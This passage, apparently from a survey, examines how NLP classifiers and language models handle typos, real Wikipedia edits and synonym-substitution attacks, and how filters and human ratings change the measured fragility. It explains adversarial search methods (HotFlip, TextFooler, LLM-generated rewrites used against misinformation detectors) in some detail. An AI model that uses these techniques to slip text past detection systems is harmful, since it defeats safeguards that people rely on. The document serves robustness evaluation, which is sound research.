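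Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, use a third unit, the chance that each character changes. They fed 300 damaged passages of Wikipedia text to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and measured how badly it predicted each next piece of text, using negative log-likelihood (lower is better). The score was 3.92 on clean text, 5.91 when 5% of characters were keyboard slips, and 4.21 when 5% of words were swapped for synonyms. The typing errors raised the score far more than the synonyms did, but they also hit several times as many words, because a five-letter word has a 23% chance of being damaged ($1-0.95^5$) when each character has a 5% chance of changing.

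In the same table, loss does not always rise with the amount of noise, so a loss curve can be a misleading measure of severity. When the rate of keyboard slips rose from 30% to 50%, the negative log-likelihood fell from 7.19 to 6.96, even though the text had not become clearer and GPT-2's responses drifted further from its responses to clean text. Perhaps heavily garbled text breaks into many very short pieces, each fairly easy to guess.

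### What the model sees

Most language models receive text as tokens rather than letters. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed list, with common words as single tokens and rare words split into several. The model receives only the identity of each token. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, give the example of "person" and "peorsn". A human reader sees the same six letters in a slightly different order. If "person" is a single token, the model receives different input for the scrambled version, with no sign of the shared letters. It has to infer the meaning from context or from training examples that contained the misspelling.

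The same typing error can therefore be mild for one model and severe for another, depending on how each model's tokenizer splits the misspelled word. Image blur has no close parallel to this. Moradi and Samwald's results fit this explanation. On film reviews, one character-level edit lowered the score of ELMo, an older model that builds words from characters, by 11.2 points, and BERT's by 17.4. But ELMo also started lower, at 87.6% against 92.2%, and differs from BERT in many ways besides its input.

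Classifiers that read characters can also be vulnerable. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) attacked a news classifier of this kind and found that changing one letter could greatly change the model's internal representation of a word. After they changed "local" to "loral", its nearest neighbours in that representation were "moral" and "coral".

Chan and colleagues looked for such effects in GPT-2 by comparing its activations on clean and damaged text, layer by layer. Keyboard slips and random characters left the activations least similar to the clean ones, while shuffling the tokens within a stretch of text left them fairly similar. Chan and colleagues point out that this comparison is confounded. A misspelled word may take up three tokens where the correct one took up one, which shifts the position of every later word. The fortieth token of the damaged text is then compared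 with the fortieth of the clean text, even though they belong to different words. The results therefore don't establish that GPT-2 depends more on spelling than on word order.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They replaced tokens one for one, either at random or by searching for the replacement that most increased the model's loss, and used the same positions for both methods. The searched replacements damaged the output more in all six models tested (four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models), so average and worst-case robustness differ here too. None of the models was used as a classifier, and all are small and old by current standards, so the study is better evidence about mechanisms than about how robust classifiers are now.

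### Do readers still give the same answer?

HotFlip includes one of the better checks on whether altered text keeps its label, although its errors come from an adversarial search. The classifier sorted news items into World, Sports, Business, and Science and Technology. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in an item about a township's 100th birthday moved it from World to Science and Technology, with 95% confidence. Ebrahimi and colleagues took 600 items that the classifier had labelled correctly and altered half of them so that it mislabelled every one. At least three paid online workers then labelled each item. Their median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean items and 85.71% on the altered ones.

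Human accuracy fell by less than two points on texts chosen because the classifier got all of them wrong. This is strong evidence that most of the labels still applied, but it doesn't give a validity rate, because workers also make mistakes through carelessness or because the original text was hard, and a median may not reflect a few badly damaged texts. The attack also rejected any change that produced another word in the vocabulary, and without that filter human accuracy might have fallen further.

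Moradi and Samwald asked 20 people to each compare 30 altered texts with their originals. On average, 94% of the texts were understandable and had kept their meaning. This set included all the character-level edits, along with repeated words and changes of verb form. Even if the other 6% all had wrong labels, they couldn't account for the 15 points BERT lost on film reviews after a single inserted letter. For deleted words, synonyms, added or removed negations and reordered words, only 39% of the texts still made sense with the original label, 12% needed a new label, and 49% no longer made sense.

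Deleting a word can change a sentence's meaning, since the word may be "not", but a single-character typo can do the same. Drop one letter and "an immortal performance" becomes "an immoral performance", or "never dull" becomes "ever dull". A stray space turns "a notable film" into "a not able film". A spelling checker would miss all three. MULTYPO's rule about first letters prevents "ever", but its rules don't exclude "immoral". The program also skips numbers and number words, because changing a number would change the answer to an arithmetic problem. A tester who wants to keep the labels safe could add HotFlip's vocabulary filter, but this would also remove a kind of slip that people really make.

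How often do scrambled letters produce another word? Sperduti and Moreo searched the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, for words that share their first letter, last letter and set of inner letters with another word, as "form" does with "from". They found 1,372 among 1.09 million distinct words, or about 0.12%. That figure makes the problem look smaller than it is, because "from" and "could" are on the list. The words occur 1,828 times each on average, which comes to about 2.5 million occurrences, or some 2.5% of a corpus of roughly 100 million words. (Dropped and mistyped letters create further pairs that this search didn't cover.)

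Context usually settles which word the writer meant. Sperduti and Moreo hid the word in each of 2.55 million sentences and had BERT choose between the candidates, which it did correctly 96.58% of the time. It did much worse on a few pairs, such as "spectre" and "sceptre", where it correctly identified "spectre" only 39% of the time. Pairs like these, where both words are plausible in the same sentence, are the dangerous ones for a benchmark. A reader can see the typing error in "a letter form my sister", but has no reason to suspect that "an immoral performance" was meant to be "an immortal performance".

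They also trained two small versions of BERT from scratch, one on ordinary Wikipedia text and one on text with the inner letters of every word sorted alphabetically. On a standard set of language tasks, the first model averaged 0.712 and the second 0.675. With four times as much training, the second reached 0.709, so nearly all the evidence these tasks depend on must survive the scrambling. The exception was judging whether a sentence is grammatical, where the second model was still well behind.

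### Results on language models from 2025

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, adding typing errors to the test items but not to the instructions. At a 10% error rate, the Qwen models scored almost the same as before on XNLI, where the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, but fell from just over 50% to about 45% on reading comprehension. On school arithmetic problems, Qwen fell from about 40% on clean text to about 27% at a 70% error rate, and Gemma fell from about 48% to 33% at a 40% rate. Zhao and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the harm from typing errors. This is plausible, since a misreading has more chances to affect the answer when a solution takes several steps.

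The contrast is less convincing at high noise rates, for much the same reason that AlexNet's small declines on ImageNet-C were misleading. As the noise rate rose from 10% to 70%, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model's average score over four languages fell from 55.8% to 43.2% on XNLI and from 53.8% to 38.8% on arithmetic. Guessing gets about a third of XNLI right and almost none of the arithmetic, so the model lost 56% of its margin over guessing on XNLI and 28% on arithmetic.

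Noise mostly hurt larger models less. With a 10% error rate, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its score across all tasks and the largest lost 3.7%. OLMo showed a similar trend, but Qwen didn't, losing 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7% from the smallest model to the largest. Language mattered at least as much as model size. Under 10% noise, Gemma's scores rose slightly in English but fell by 10.6% in Bengali, where Qwen's fell by 17.5%.

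The largest of these models has 13 billion parameters, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Sperduti and Moreo cite work from 2023 in which GPT-4 handled heavily garbled text well. If that holds for later models, moderate typing noise in English may no longer separate the best of them, and harder tasks and less common languages will be more informative. Zhao and colleagues used problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, in five languages. Accuracy fell there too as the error rate rose, but they tested only Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters.

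### Why some noise hurts more

Zhang, Pan and colleagues propose in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations* (2021) that the kinds of noise a model detects most easily reduce its performance most. They call this ease of detection "learnability" and measure it with an experiment modelled on a randomised trial.

Take a set of film reviews, throw away the sentiment labels and toss a coin for each review to give it a new label, 0 or 1. Then damage each review labelled 1 with probability $p$, and leave the reviews labelled 0 alone. Train a model to predict the new labels. Since the coin ignored what the reviews say, the damage is the only useful clue. Finally, take test reviews labelled 1 and show the model both the clean version $x$ and the damaged version $x^*$:

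$$\text{learnability}=\Pr\big[f_p(x^*)=1\big]-\Pr\big[f_p(x)=1\big]$$

A model that has learned to spot the noise answers 1 for the damaged reviews and 0 for the clean ones, and its learnability is close to 1. If it can't tell them apart, the difference is zero. Zhang and colleagues repeat this for several values of $p$ and take the area under the resulting curve, with $p$ on a logarithmic scale, as the average learnability. These are some of their values for IMDB reviews:

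| Noise | Example | XLNet | TextRNN | Average of four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces added or removed | "thenand" | 1.64 | 0.88 | 1.36 |
| Words shuffled | | 1.74 | 0.59 | 1.42 |
| Punctuation doubled | "today.." | 1.09 | 2.05 | 1.50 |
| Keyboard slips | "rarw" | 1.59 | 1.56 | 1.58 |
| Random capitals | "quiEt" | 1.58 | 2.04 | 1.72 |
| Abbreviations | "wuz" | 1.78 | 2.22 | 1.79 |
| Look-alike letters | "wâş" | 1.82 | 2.09 | 1.93 |
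| Digits for letters | "qui3t" | 1.82 | 2.46 | 2.07 |

They then trained the same models on clean reviews with their real labels and tested them on noisy reviews. Across four models, eight kinds of noise and three datasets, higher learnability correlated with a larger drop in accuracy. This correlation wasn't inevitable, because the models in this second experiment were trained only on clean reviews. Higher learnability also correlated with a larger benefit from adding noisy examples to the training data.

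The account usefully treats robustness as a property of a model and a kind of noise together. TextRNN, an older and simpler network than XLNet, barely detects shuffled words but readily detects doubled punctuation, so the account predicts that the two networks will have different weaknesses. Another advantage is that noise can't make the coin-toss labels wrong. The drops in accuracy are less secure because they rely on inherited labels, and shuffling all the words of a review may well destroy some of the evidence for its sentiment. The account is also a correlation, and it doesn't explain why a model detects one kind of noise and misses another. Missing a change is good only when the change doesn't affect the correct answer. A model that failed to detect an inserted "not" would have low learnability for negation and would look robust to it.

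### Tests made from real edits

A tester can also collect changes that people have already made, rather than imitate errors. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, did this for reading comprehension, where a model answers questions about a passage. Many such benchmarks use passages from Wikipedia, which keeps every past version of its articles. Wu and colleagues replaced each passage with its version after the next edit and left the question and answers unchanged. They kept an item only if all its accepted answers still appeared in the new passage. The edits include grammar corrections, added facts and vandalism.

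On SQuAD, a widely used benchmark of this kind, the effect was small. Sixteen BERT-type models lost at most 1.0% of their score on the first version and 1.5% on the second, which includes questions that the passage doesn't answer. Most of the larger language models tested on the full sets lost similar amounts.

The bigger SQuAD losses in the paper come from two challenge sets, which Wu and colleagues built by searching for passages on which the BERT-type models failed. The search could treat the newer version of a passage as the original and the older one as the edited text if that produced more failures. GPT-4o scored 93.2% on the originals in the first challenge set and 85.9% on the edited passages. Failures evidently carry over from one kind of model to another, but because the search selected passages that caused failures, the drop doesn't measure the harm done by a typical edit.

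Wu and colleagues also checked whether people could still answer the questions after the edits. They took 210 cases from SQuAD 2.0 in which at least one model had been right before the edit and wrong after it. Two people answered each question from the edited passage alone, and a third settled disagreements. Their answers matched the accepted ones in 86% of cases, so in about 29 cases the model may not have been at fault. The share of valid items in the whole test set is probably higher, because items with wrong labels tend to be more common among the failures.

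One of the paper's examples shows how the automatic filter can miss a problem. In the passage, Jacksonville suffered from urban sprawl after World War II, and the question was what it suffered from after World War I. The correct response was that the question couldn't be answered from the passage. A vandal then changed the numeral in the passage, and two models answered "rapid urban sprawl". The filter only checks whether certain words are still present, so it can't detect that an edit has made an unanswerable question answerable, or at least made it unclear which war the passage refers to.

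The same weakness makes some of the larger drops hard to interpret. Averaged over 13 language models, scores fell by 22.2% on DROP, a benchmark whose questions require counting and arithmetic, and by 3.9% on a set of yes-or-no questions. An edit that updates a number can change the correct answer to an arithmetic question, even if the old answer still appears elsewhere in the passage, and the human check covered only SQuAD. Some of the drop on DROP may therefore come from wrong labels, although Wu and colleagues take it as a sign that real edits impair numerical reasoning.

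Real edits also have no obvious severity scale. The number of bytes an edit changed was almost uncorrelated with whether a model failed. The edit's location mattered more. Among answerable questions, edits left the sentence containing the answer untouched in 71.5% of the cases where every model stayed right, but in only 34.5% of the failures.

### Synthetic or collected errors

With synthetic errors, the tester knows exactly what changed, can apply the same noise to any dataset at any rate, and can leave numbers or the word "not" unchanged. Errors collected from real edits include changes that nobody thought to program, but they are available only where a record of edits exists, and models may have seen the edited pages in training.

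Collected errors may not be the fairer test. Zhao and colleagues damaged the same test items with MULTYPO, with errors collected from Wikipedia's edit history, and with the cruder program that ignores the keyboard. On arithmetic at a 70% rate, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 38.8% with MULTYPO's errors, 16.4% with the collected ones and 12.0% with the crude ones. Zhao and colleagues describe MULTYPO's effects as generally lying between those of the other two, but in their table the model scored highest with MULTYPO in 12 of 15 comparisons. They also mention that some of the collected errors replace a word with one that has a different meaning. The collected errors may therefore be harder partly because they make some of the original answers wrong. If they also change number words, that would help explain the low arithmetic score.

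Synthetic noise can also prepare a model for real edits. Wu and colleagues retrained several BERT-type models on passages damaged by 13 automatic methods, then tested them on the first challenge set. Retraining generally helped, in some cases more than retraining on real Wikipedia edits did, so the two kinds of noise must have something in common for these models. The retrained models still did clearly worse on the edited passages than on the originals.

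## Replacing words: generating substitutes and filtering them

Replacing words with synonyms tests whether a classifier gives the same answer when a text is reworded without changing its meaning. This is closer to what most people mean by understanding a text than recognizing misspelled words is. Synonyms are also harder to generate automatically than typing errors. A program can misspell "superb" using only a keyboard layout, but to replace it, the program has to find a word that means the same in that particular sentence. Most programs can't do this reliably, so they propose many words and then try to filter out the bad ones. The filter heavily affects how fragile a classifier looks.

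### The standard procedure

Most substitution methods are adversarial searches. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, describe the usual steps, which start from a text that the classifier labels correctly:

1. List candidate substitutes for each word.
2. Decide in which order to replace the words.
3. Replace them one at a time, discarding any version that breaks a set of constraints, such as a minimum similarity to the original.
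4. Stop when the classifier's prediction changes.

To decide the order, most methods remove or hide each word in turn and record how much the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. If $x_{-i}$ is the text $x$ without its $i$-th word, the importance of that word is

$$I_i=P_f(y\mid x)-P_f(y\mid x_{-i}).$$

In "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb", the word "superb" would probably rank first. The search therefore begins with the words that provide most of the evidence for the label, and a poor substitute for one of these words is the most likely to make the label wrong.

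If no substitute for a word changes the prediction, the program usually keeps the one that reduced the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) still chooses replacements this way, trying a word's WordNet synonyms from most to least similar. A tester can also skip the search and replace words at random, as Desai and colleagues did in half of their test sets, but this still requires a source of substitutes.

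### Where the substitutes come from

WordNet groups words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense of a word. Chiang and Lee give the example of a film review that reads "I highly recommend it". In the sense of expressing a good opinion, WordNet's only synonym for "recommend" is "commend". In the sense of pushing for something, as when a travel agent recommends staying at home, the synonyms are "urge" and "advocate". A program that takes synonyms from every sense of the word can turn the review into "I highly urge it".

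PWWS, a method from 2019, does pool the synonyms from all of a word's senses. Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 of its successful attacks on a BERT model that sorts news items by topic, in which PWWS had replaced 26,600 words. Only 20.2% of the substitutes were synonyms in the sense the original text intended, while 75.4% were synonyms in some other sense. About 3.8% were different forms of the same word, such as a noun in place of a verb.

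The 75.4% estimates how many substitutes have the wrong sense, not how many labels are wrong. A program decided which sense each word had, and such programs make mistakes, particularly because some of WordNet's senses are close to one another. A substitute with the wrong sense can leave the label correct. For example, "I highly urge it" is poor English, but most readers would still call the review positive. Even so, it is hard to describe a test as measuring robustness to synonyms when three quarters of its substitutes appear to have the wrong sense.

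Another source is a word embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers (a vector) so that words from similar contexts have similar vectors. A program can use a word's nearest neighbours as substitutes. But opposites also occur in similar contexts, since people write "the acting is good" and "the acting is bad" in similar reviews. TextFooler, a widely used method from 2019, therefore uses "counter-fitted" vectors, which their developers adjusted to bring known synonyms together and push known antonyms apart.

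Programs can also get substitutes from a masked language model, such as BERT, which is trained to predict hidden words from their context. The program either hides the word and collects BERT's top predictions, or leaves it visible and collects the words to which BERT assigns a high probability in that position. These substitutes tend to be fluent, but they may not preserve the meaning. For example, "terrible" fits the gap in "The acting is ___" as well as "superb" does. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a paper on attacks on automated peer review, includes a case where BERT-Attack, a method of this kind, changed "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery" in a scientific paper.

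Chiang and Lee took the words that TextFooler had replaced in the news items and drew 30 candidates for each from three sources. On average, the 30 candidates divided as follows:

| Source | Synonyms in the right sense | Synonyms in another sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours among counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
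| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Of the 30 embedding neighbours, only about one was a synonym of the original word in any of its senses. Chiang and Lee regard most of the words in the last column as unrelated to the original, though they did not have people judge them. Some are probably acceptable, because WordNet's synonym sets are small. For example, "I highly endorse it" would suit the film review, but "endorse" is in neither of the synonym sets for "recommend" above. A shorter list of candidates might contain a larger share of good ones, but attack developers seldom use short lists because they make attacks succeed less often.

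*Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution* (2025) argues that a good substitute has to fit its context as well as share a meaning with the original word. In its survey, people preferred substitutes from a context-sensitive method even to the reference answers. Such a method is useful for a writing aid, but a robustness test also needs substitutes that preserve the sentence's verdict, which a word can reverse even when it fits the sentence perfectly.

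### How the filters work

With so few good candidates, nearly everything depends on the constraints. The most common ones measure the similarity between two vectors $u$ and $v$ by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A word filter compares the vectors of the original word and its substitute and rejects pairs whose similarity is below a threshold, which is 0.5 in TextFooler. Other methods set a maximum distance between the vectors instead. Morris and colleagues point out that the two rules are equivalent for vectors of length 1, because $\lVert u-v\rVert^2=2-2\cos(u,v)$. A similarity threshold of 0.5 allows a distance of up to 1, and 0.9 allows up to about 0.45.

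Chiang and Lee tested how well such a filter can separate synonyms in the right sense from each kind of bad substitute. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve. The counter-fitted vectors scored 0.980 against antonyms and 0.900 or more against random words, but only 0.627 against synonyms in the wrong sense. They scored 0.433, worse than guessing, against other forms of the same word. Forms like "recommends" tend to be closer to "recommend" than synonyms like "commend" are, so a stricter threshold removes real synonyms sooner than changes of tense or number.

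Embedding neighbours are used in robustness guarantees as well as in attacks. *S-GBT* (2026) aims to prove that no combination of substitutes can change a classifier's prediction, and defines a word's synonyms as its nearest neighbours within a fixed distance in the embedding space. Such a proof is reassuring if the neighbours are synonyms, but if they include words that reverse a review's verdict, it guarantees that the classifier will get the reversed review wrong.

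Sentence filters compare whole passages. A program called a sentence encoder turns each passage into one vector, and the filter requires the cosine between the old and new vectors to exceed a threshold. Changing one word in a long passage alters its vector only slightly, whatever the new word means. To see why, suppose that an encoder simply added up the vectors of $n$ words, each of length 1 and at right angles to all the others. Replacing one word with a completely unrelated one would then give a cosine of

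$$\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

TextFooler compares a window of 15 words around each substitution. With a simple encoder that gives every word equal weight, replacing one of these words with an unrelated one would give a similarity of 14/15, or about 0.93. Real encoders are much more complex, but Chiang and Lee found similar behaviour in practice. They replaced between one and ten words per text with substitutes of a single kind and measured the similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, which many attacks use. Even when the substitutes were random common words, the average similarity stayed above roughly 0.80, while attacks often set their threshold at about 0.85 or lower. Comparing whole texts instead of windows raised the similarity further.

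Antonyms scored about the same as synonyms in this experiment, so whether an antonym gets through depends on which filter a method uses. A word filter with counter-fitted vectors will catch nearly all of them. BERT sometimes proposes antonyms, and a method that takes its candidates from BERT and checks only sentence similarity has little protection against them.

Some methods add a grammar checker. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which one popular checker, LanguageTool, had found no errors, and put an average of 4.37 verbs per item into the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported 0.97 errors per item. The word filter is also weakest on verb forms, so neither check reliably stops a program from changing "recommend" to "recommends".

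### Stricter filters on film reviews

Morris and colleagues asked what would happen to attacks if the filters matched human judgement. They began by separating four constraints that an altered text might have to meet, and illustrated them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?":

- **Semantics:** the text keeps its meaning. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks this constraint.
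- **Grammaticality:** the alteration adds no grammatical errors, such as "Shall I compares thee".
- **Overlap:** the new text shares most of its characters or words with the old one. Heavy misspelling breaks this constraint even where the line remains readable.
- **Non-suspicion:** readers don't suspect that anyone has altered the text. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning but is an unlikely thing for Shakespeare to have written.

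Which constraints matter depends on the purpose. Someone trying to get a plagiarized essay past a detector needs good grammar, while people sharing an illegal copy of a book may not care if it looks altered.

Morris and colleagues showed online workers the original and altered passages side by side and asked how far they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning." An average of 4 counted as preserving the meaning. They chose this wording because earlier studies had often asked whether two texts were similar, and two long texts that differ in one word can seem very similar even if that word states the verdict.

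Ten workers rated each of 100 successful attacks per method and dataset. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and those from GeneticAttack, an older method, averaged 2.70. One review praised a director and two colleagues for "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride", which TextFooler changed to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The workers often disagreed. On average, the most popular of the five answers got only about five of the ten votes, so the average scores don't reflect the considerable uncertainty about what counts as the same meaning.

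Morris and colleagues then used people's ratings to set the thresholds. For the word filter, they asked workers whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, compared the answers with the words' cosine similarity, and chose a minimum of 0.9. With that minimum fixed, they generated attacks at five sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had people rate 100 texts at each. At 0.98, the workers agreed on average that the meaning was the same. The resulting method, TFAdjusted, searches the same way TextFooler does but uses these thresholds, a different sentence encoder and LanguageTool.

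These are the results against BERT classifiers on three collections of reviews, the first of which consists of single sentences about films:

| Reviews | Attack success, TextFooler | Attack success, TFAdjusted | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Review | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |

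On the single-sentence reviews, attack success fell by 76 percentage points while the average rating rose by 0.81. The altered texts also became harder to spot. Workers' accuracy at telling them from real texts fell from 69.2% to 58.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

The word filter made the most difference. When Morris and colleagues removed only this filter, the success rate on the single-sentence reviews rose from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the sentence filter raised it to 28.7%, and removing the grammar checker raised it to only 11.6%. The search method mattered much less than the filters. With the strict filters in place, GeneticAttack's search succeeded on 12.0% of these reviews, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's, but it needed about 4,430 queries to the classifier per attack instead of 27. Earlier work had reported higher success rates for TextFooler than for GeneticAttack, and Morris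 and colleagues attribute the difference to TextFooler's looser filters.

### Training on filtered and unfiltered examples

Developers often add successful attacks to a classifier's training data to try to make it more robust. Attacks with wrong labels could teach the classifier mistakes. Morris and colleagues tried this kind of training with attacks from both TextFooler and TFAdjusted. Starting from 9,595 training reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 altered reviews and TFAdjusted only 825. They added each set to the original training data, trained BERT for ten rounds, and repeated the process with five random starting points.

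The unfiltered examples slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary test reviews, while the filtered ones slightly increased it. There were nine times as many unfiltered examples, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of quality from that of quantity. A random sample of 825 TextFooler examples would have been a useful control. Neither set made BERT significantly harder to attack. Results varied considerably between training runs, which may explain why TextFooler's developers had reported an improvement in robustness. Morris and colleagues suggest that the developers might have trained only one model on each set.

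### Is BERT robust to real synonyms?

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) went further in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, arguing that most of the apparent fragility comes from bad substitutes. They ran four methods against BERT on news items and Yelp reviews. Workers then looked at 100 substitutions per method, each shown with a little surrounding text, and rated how far they agreed that the meaning was the same, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 5 meant "somewhat agree".

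| Method | Candidates | Main filters | Attack success on news | Average meaning rating | Substitutions rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 embedding neighbours | words 0.5, sentences 0.878 | 85.0% | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | none | 65.0% | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 48 BERT guesses | sentences 0.2 | 79.4% | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 50 BERT guesses | sentences 0.936 | 14.3% | 1.85 | 3% |

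BAE had the lowest rating despite having the strictest sentence filter. This agrees with Chiang and Lee's later finding that the output of sentence encoders barely changes when a word is replaced with a bad substitute. Human raters also need careful instructions. In a trial run, many of Hauser and colleagues' workers accepted "good" and "bad" as interchangeable, apparently because both words fit the same sentences, so the final questionnaire included a note on the difference.

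An attack usually replaces several words, and Hauser and colleagues count it as valid only if every substitution is acceptable. If $p(i)$ is the probability that an attack replaces $i$ words and $q$ is the share of acceptable substitutions, they estimate the share of valid attacks as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}p(i)\,q^{\,i}.$$

TextFooler's $q$ is about 0.24, so an attack that replaces one word has a 24% chance of being valid. The chance falls to 6% with two words and 1.4% with three. The average chance across each method's attacks is about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. Hauser and colleagues therefore estimate that between 96% and 99% of the successful attacks fail to preserve meaning.

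The estimate assumes that good and bad substitutions are spread evenly over the attacks. If some texts receive mostly good substitutes and others mostly bad ones, the share of valid attacks could be considerably higher. Hauser and colleagues think their figures for this share are more likely to be too high, because readers may reject a sentence with several changes even if they would accept each change alone. Both effects seem plausible, and only ratings of complete texts could show which is larger.

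The bigger limitation is that the estimate is about whether the meaning changed, not whether the correct label did. A news item about football is still a sports item if one of its nine new words slightly changes the meaning. Studies that ask people to label the texts find far more usable ones, as the next section describes for larger samples. The 96% to 99% figure is strong evidence against calling these methods synonym substitution, but it doesn't imply that BERT was right to change its prediction in nearly all of those cases.

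Hauser and colleagues also found that the attacks rely on rare words. In the news data, the median original word occurred 736 times in the training set, and TextFooler's median substitute occurred 18 times. When they retrained BERT on text with words randomly replaced by neighbours in the embedding space, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 52.4% on news and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp. They then added a second defence that makes eight copies of each input, randomly replaces up to 40% of the words in each, and combines the eight outputs. This reduced success rates to about 4%. But the attacks had not targeted the second defence, and Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker could adapt to the complete system.

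Many of the failures occur because the substitutes are rare words, but they may still count against the classifier. If a substitute is a true synonym, the label is still correct even if the word is rare, so a classifier that mislabels the text has a weakness. It is fair for a robustness test to include unfamiliar words, just as ImageNet-C was designed to test image classifiers on unfamiliar kinds of damage.

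Hauser and colleagues' most persuasive evidence comes from correcting one detail of TextFooler. Its sentence filter compares each new version with the previous version instead of the original, so the text can drift a long way in small steps. They made the filter compare every version with the original and then raised the thresholds:

| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Attack success on news | Attack success on Yelp |
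|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 7.5% | 11.1% |

On Yelp, the same classifier can look very unreliable or fairly reliable depending on two numbers the tester chooses. Hauser and colleagues see this as a sign that BERT is much more robust than the literature suggested. This seems a fair criticism of attack success rates of 80% or 90%.

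A low attack success rate under strict filters can mean either that the classifier handles synonyms well or that the filters left few synonyms to try. Hauser and colleagues raise this objection to Morris and colleagues' thresholds, noting that people had accepted many substitutions that scored below them. The objection also applies to Hauser and colleagues' own stricter settings.

A single similarity threshold can't reliably tell a substitution that exposes a classifier's mistake from one that changes the meaning enough to justify a new prediction. Morris and colleagues list an attack on a negative review that conceded the film "could be a passable date film". TextFooler changed "passable" to "presentable", and BERT went from 99.1% confidence that the review was negative to 86.6% that it was positive. Most readers would probably keep the original label, so this looks like a mistake by BERT.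 The attack failed under the strict filters, so the review counted in BERT's favour. The same filters also blocked a change from "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", where a changed prediction was arguably justified.

Even with strict filters, some substitutions that barely alter a review still change the classifier's prediction. In a review advising readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack, changing "film" to "films" changed BERT's prediction. In another, changing "some clever bits" to "some clever traits" moved the prediction from 61% negative to 57% positive. The second review was already close to the decision boundary, so the first failure is more serious. The first also fits Chiang and Lee's observation that TFAdjusted often changes only the form of a word. At high thresholds, the method increasingly tests whether a classifier tolerates small grammatical errors, and less how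 it handles synonyms.

The evidence supports a weaker claim than the title of Hauser and colleagues' paper. BERT withstands most of the close substitutions that these searches can find, but it still makes some indefensible mistakes. These figures don't give its error rate on true synonyms, because the filters admit bad substitutes and reject good ones.

### Substitutes from large language models

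Large language models can avoid the worst of these problems because they can use the whole sentence as context when proposing a word. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early method of this kind, called LLM-Attack. It prompts a language model with a sentence and one of its words to generate 15 synonyms that would preserve the sentence's meaning and grammar, and it does not replace names or pronouns. The earlier method BAE had turned the film title "Stupid Teenagers Must Die" into "Stupid Teenagers I Died", and had changed a "silly film" into a "wonderful film".

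Two people then labelled the texts that had fooled BERT. Their answers matched the inherited label for 89.1% of LLM-Attack's texts, 78.3% of TextFooler's and 77.2% of BAE's, although the two older methods had the same extra filters as LLM-Attack. The figure for unaltered reviews was 90.2%, so LLM-Attack's texts were nearly as clear as the originals. The attacks still succeeded against 25.5% of single-sentence film reviews, 53.7% of IMDB reviews and 42.3% of Yelp reviews. If the two evaluators' judgements are representative, BERT makes many real mistakes on changes people would hardly notice, which is evidence against the stronger readings of Hauser and colleagues' argument.

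A language model can also rewrite phrases that single-word methods cannot handle. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) ask a model to reword each part of a text, and they split its answer into small edits. One rewritten sentence about food prices gives three separate edits, including "is resulting in" to "has caused" and "discontent" to "unease". A search then applies the edits in different combinations until the classifier's prediction changes. This keeps more of the original than using the whole rewritten sentence.

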